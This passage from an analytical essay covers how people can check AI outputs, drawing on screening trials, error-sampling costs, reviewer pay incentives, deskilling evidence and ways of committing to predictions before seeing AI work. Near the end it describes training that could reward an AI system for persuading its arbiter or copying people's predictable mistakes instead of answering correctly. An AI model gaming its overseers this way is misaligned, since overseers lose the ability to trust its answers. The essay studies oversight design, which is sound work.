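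These radiologists behaved quite differently from the pathology experts who moved about halfway towards an AI's estimate. The radiologists may have discounted the AI's marks because they knew this kind of AI raises many false alarms. Doing so would help in Strasbourg, where most of the AI's errors were false alarms, but would do harm in London, where the AI's faint signals were sometimes the only warning of a cancer.

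Screening can also go well when radiologists use AI from the start. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women, so it is strong evidence that this arrangement is at least as safe as two human readers. It had no group in which people and the AI read separately, so it can't show which of the two arrangements is better. England began a larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

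### What carries over to other AI systems

Breast screening makes it unusually easy to compare people with an AI. Both answer one narrow question about the same four images, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can usually show who was right. An organisation that uses AI to assess a foreign army or review a safety plan has a much vaguer question and may never learn the answer. Even in screening, a diagnosis three years later does not prove that the cancer was visible on the original images.

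The two sides also have comparable skill, and the AI is often the better reader, so many of the disputes exposed cancers that people had missed. The 11 extra cancers in GEMINI and most of the one-sided detections in the companion NHS study are much stronger evidence that an AI can check people than that people can check an AI. The most relevant evidence that people can check an AI comes from ScreenTrustCAD and the nationwide study. ScreenTrustCAD's radiologists found 18 cancers in women the AI had passed. In the nationwide study, 8,032 women went to a consensus discussion although the AI had tagged their mammograms as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. People had to work through hundreds of disputes for each AI error they caught.

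Mammography systems mark areas with boxes without giving reasons. A radiologist can ignore an unconvincing box, but two fluent pages from a language model about the same shadow might be harder to dismiss. So although radiologists in these studies underused AI warnings, people could still rely too much on AI in other settings.

The arbiters' trouble in seeing what other trained people had missed is more likely to arise outside breast screening too, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to mammograms. Arbiters would have the same trouble with an AI error that people in general find hard to recognise. An ultrasound scan or a biopsy can give arbiters the new evidence they need, but in ordinary arbitration a woman gets those tests only if the arbiters already find the image suspicious.

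Warren and colleagues suggest recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident. A service could not do this for every woman the AI flags, because the AI arm would have recalled nearly 12% of women without cancer before arbitration, compared with about 3% afterwards. It could do this for the few strongest flags. It could also test a small random sample of the women whose flags arbiters dismiss, which would show within weeks how many cancers the arbiters are missing.

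## Rare errors, cost and tasks people cannot do unaided

In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists had to disagree with the AI about 138 times to find one cancer that it had missed. More accurate AI systems push that number up. Suppose an AI system is wrong on one yes/no question in 1,000, and a human team is right 85% of the time, with errors independent of the AI's. Then:

judgements per detected error = 1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.85) ≈ 1,180

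Over those 1,180 questions, the team will also contradict about 176 correct AI answers. By the yield formula given earlier, the AI is wrong in only about 0.6% of the disputes.

If each judgement costs $20 and each adjudication $200, finding one error costs about $59,000, more than half of it for adjudication. A team that was right 99% of the time would still need about 1,010 judgements per error but would raise only about 10 false alarms, cutting the cost to about $22,000. Using more accurate people therefore mainly saves the arbiter's time. The arbiter also has to be extremely accurate, because one who wrongly sided with the less accurate team in 1% of its false alarms would record nearly two nonexistent errors for every real one.

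### Choosing which answers to check

Few organisations could afford to repeat everything, so they have to choose a sample. Each way of choosing has a blind spot:

| Sample | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Estimating the overall error rate | Most rare errors, because it contains so few |
| High stakes | Preventing the most harmful mistakes | Faults in routine answers, even if important decisions later rely on them |
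| Novel cases | Finding errors on unfamiliar questions | Old errors on familiar questions |
| Low AI confidence | Finding errors where the AI is unsure | Confident errors |

The border example is a high-stakes question, but a search for novel cases could easily miss it, because the same army had trained in the same valley for three autumns.

Suppose an AI system gives 100,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the organisation can afford 5,000 separate judgements. A random sample would contain about five errors, and the team would catch about four. If the 5,000 least confident answers contained 40 errors, the team would catch at most 34, and probably fewer, since those questions may be hard for people too. Sampling by confidence would find more errors here, but it would miss the 60 among the more confident answers.

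Confident errors are common. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so checking only the hedged answers would find more errors per check but miss most of them.

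Numerical confidence can fail in the same way. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which two small models assigned an average probability of at least 95%. Rejecting the most doubtful fifth of these answers raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, because it made right and wrong answers alike look almost certain. Some confident errors are also common human misconceptions, which models can reproduce (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026). A human team may well share these misconceptions.

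For making decisions, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) recommends sending people only the cases the AI is uncertain about. An organisation that also wants to monitor the AI has to send them some confident answers too. But a random sample of 1,000 from the 95,000 more confident answers in the example would contain 0.6 errors on average, and more often than not it would contain none. Checking such a sample can show that confident errors are uncommon, but it is a poor way to find the few that exist.

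A mixed sample can still give a fair estimate of the total number of errors if the organisation records each answer's chance of selection. Each error found in a group where the team samples one answer in 95 counts as 95 errors, while each error found in a fully checked group counts as one.

### Paying people to look for rare errors

People who check an AI system that is nearly always right have little reason to try hard. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI improves. An employer might then rationally choose a less reliable AI system, or drop human oversight and accept occasional failures.

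The reason is easiest to see with a bonus for each correct answer. Suppose a reviewer can either copy the AI's answer or spend $2 worth of effort checking it, which catches 80% of errors. If the AI's error rate is *p*, checking raises the reviewer's chance of being right by 0.8*p*. The reviewer will bother only if:

bonus × 0.8*p* ≥ $2

The bonus must be at least $25 per correct answer if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $250 at 1% and $2,500 at 0.1%. The employer would have to pay it on almost every answer, including those the AI got right by itself.

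Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the necessary pay grows without limit as AI errors become rarer under any rule that bases pay only on accuracy, including spot checks and rewards for agreeing with colleagues. For complex rules, the minimum pay they prove necessary grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, much more slowly than in the example.

Their remedy is for the employer to plant errors in the AI's answers. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the employer pays $50 for each one corrected, a reviewer who corrects 80% of them earns an average of $2 per task (5% × 80% × $50). This covers the effort of checking, however rarely the AI makes real mistakes. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to spot the planted ones and ignore everything else.

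Having people judge separately from the AI avoids much of this problem because they have no AI answer to copy. Someone who makes no effort will do badly however good the AI is, so ordinary rewards for accuracy can work, but only if the organisation knows enough of the right answers to score people and can stop them from consulting another AI.

There is some evidence that good AI makes people less careful. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran a field experiment on recruiters working with AI of varying quality. The HBS AI Institute's description of the experiment warns that workers with very good AI may follow its recommendations without thinking.

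### Do people lose the skill?

Even motivated people may get worse at a task they seldom do unaided. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

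The fall was large for such a short period, and other things had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the patients differed somewhat in age, sex and reason for referral. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for several of these differences, but they could not adjust for everything. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which may partly be because their rates were unusually high in the months before AI was introduced.

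In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors might be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole bowel surface. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better trials must establish whether the effect is real.

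A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but several did few examinations in the last phase.

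Both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of vigilance might therefore fade after doctors stop using AI. But the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, so it does not rule out a lasting effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

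How much unaided work would prevent a loss of skill? *The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a simple model. If skill grows at rate φ through practice and fades at rate γ without it, and the AI fails in a share π of cases, then the share that people must work through themselves is:

γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

If φ and γ are equal and people learn nothing from cases the AI would have got right, they must do 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. If they instead learn equally from every case, the share is 50% however reliable the AI is.

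Separate judgement is probably closer to the second assumption, because people have to work through every case without help. Whether they stay in practice then depends on how much of their own work is unaided. A small team that spends most of its time on separate judgements could stay in practice even if it checked only a few percent of the AI's answers. Spreading the same checks across a whole department would give nobody enough practice.

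### Work that people cannot repeat

Practice won't help with tasks that are beyond people. No team can independently write a 300-page proof or rebuild a million-line codebase just to compare it with an AI's version. But people can often commit to something smaller before they see the AI's work, and there are four main ways to do this.

A team can **predict a result or property** of an answer it cannot produce. Suppose an AI system claims that joining every pair of *n* points on a circle with straight lines creates at most 2^(*n*−1) regions inside the circle. The team may be unable to derive a general formula, but it can count the regions for small cases. For one to six points, the highest counts are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31. The AI's formula fits the first five but gives 32 for the sixth. The team should count before seeing the formula, because someone who already expected 32 might keep counting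 until they found it.

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but people still need to know that the theorem is the one they wanted. They can first write their own formal statement of the theorem, then compare it with the AI's.

A pilot study by Ma and Eisty (2026), *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gives some support for predicting results in advance. Language models read written requirements, but not the code, and predicted what the software should do. Their predictions matched the requirements better than they matched the software's actual behaviour, although accuracy varied a lot between models and bugs.

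**Testers should write tests before seeing the work.** Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but the AI's code gives it only on orders above $50. A tester who reads the code first may write a test that expects a delivery charge on a $50 order, and the code will pass. A tester who has read only the shop's rule will expect free delivery, so their test will reveal the error.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often an AI tester mistakes a fault for correct behaviour. They inserted faults into 145 past changes to three open-source projects and had a language model write tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests treated the fault as correct, so they would fail if somebody repaired the code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. As in existing test-writing tools,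 the model could revise each test, up to six times, until the faulty code passed, which pushed it towards accepting faults.

A tester working from a specification can still miss most faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) selected only the hardest faults and found that AI-written tests detected at most about 30% of them, even when the models had a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults. All the testers were AI models, so the results don't show how well people would do.

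When a team cannot check an AI system's whole answer, it can break the problem into smaller questions that it can check. For example, an AI system might report that a large payment program can never charge a customer twice. The team cannot review the whole program, but it can ask which parts are able to charge a card, and what happens if the connection fails after a charge but before the program records it. The team and the AI answer these questions separately. If the team finds four places that can charge a card and the AI lists three, the arbiter can examine the places that appear on only one list.

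People should choose the questions and answer them first. When Shi and colleagues let an AI divide up questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the sub-answers. In 86.5% of sessions it left people nothing to answer, so they were mostly reviewing its work. A team can also miss an error by checking only part of the work. If one step of a 50-step proof is wrong, a team that checks ten random steps with 85% accuracy has a 17% chance of finding the mistake. A proof can also fail because its steps, though individually correct, don't prove the conclusion.

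A team can check an AI system's work by replicating a sample of it. Suppose the system runs 400 experiments and reports the results. The team reruns 20 of them from the original instructions without seeing what the AI found. If 20 of the 400 results are wrong, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance of including it is 5%.

Replication also misses shared misunderstandings. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two people separately scored some of the same AI replies and agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the answer was correct. But the overlapping sample included 19 replies in which the model had properly asked for missing information, and both people had marked all of them as wrong. The researchers found the problem only when they compared the labels with the written rules, and they eventually changed 247 labels.

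### When disagreement becomes a training signal

Developers may want to use the results of these comparisons to train the next AI system. The simplest approach is to reward the AI for agreeing with people, but this teaches it to copy their mistakes.

Suppose a team is wrong on 15% of yes/no questions, 10% through predictable mistakes and 5% through random slips. An AI system that was always right would agree with the team 85% of the time. One that learned to copy the predictable mistakes would agree 95% of the time, although it would be right on only 90% of questions. Training would favour the less accurate system, and the team would catch none of that system's errors because it would make the same ones.

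For example, a model trained on Sadi and colleagues' original labels might learn to guess which chief the user meant, because it would lose reward for asking.

Rewarding the AI according to the arbiter's verdicts is safer because the AI can win a dispute, but it passes the arbiter's errors on to the AI. In the earlier example, the AI system is 97% accurate, the team is 85% accurate and their errors are independent. Over 10,000 questions, an arbiter who is right 95% of the time would correctly rule against the AI 242 times and incorrectly rule against it 73 times, so about a quarter of the corrections would be false. If the AI were wrong only once in 1,000 questions, about nine in ten corrections would be false, and training on them would probably make the system worse.

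The arbiter's random mistakes may partly cancel out over many examples, but consistent ones are more dangerous because the AI can learn them. If the arbiter reads the AI's reasons, training may also reward persuading the arbiter instead of answering correctly.

Developers can reduce these risks by training only on verdicts that are based on new evidence, such as a sharper satellite image or a failed software test. They should also keep some questions with known answers out of training. If the AI agrees with people more often on those questions but isn't right more often, it is learning to imitate people.

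### Does human judgement still add information?

A team that is much less accurate than an AI system can still help find the system's errors, as long as the team disagrees with its wrong answers more often than with its right ones. If the team contradicts 85% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, a disagreement multiplies the odds of an AI error by 5.7. The multiplier is the same whether the AI errs once in ten questions or once in 1,000, but when errors are that rare, the information may cost more than it is worth.

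Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped less with a model's errors than two models' errors did with each other. This is the strongest evidence that people still add something. People may also have information the AI lacks.

However, those researchers kept only tasks on which models still made many mistakes. As AI improves, the errors that people can easily recognise may disappear first. People may be guessing on the remaining questions, and someone who guesses at random disagrees with right and wrong answers equally often. Their disagreement then gives no information about whether the AI is right, however many people the organisation hires. On the mixed set of questions described earlier, people were right and the AI wrong only 8.9% of the time, which suggests that disagreement can start to lose its value while the AI is still wrong on about a third of questions.

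Both cases can hold, but for different tasks. A team that can no longer judge whether a proof is correct may still be able to count the regions in a circle or say which theorem it wanted proved.

An organisation can test whether its team's judgement still helps to identify AI errors by giving the team a mixture of questions that the AI is known to have got right and wrong, without showing the AI's answers. If the team contradicts 60 of 100 wrong answers and 15 of 100 right ones, its judgement is still informative. If the figures are 31 and 30, it probably isn't. The test is likely to overstate the team's ability to find errors, because most of the known errors will be ones that people were able to find.
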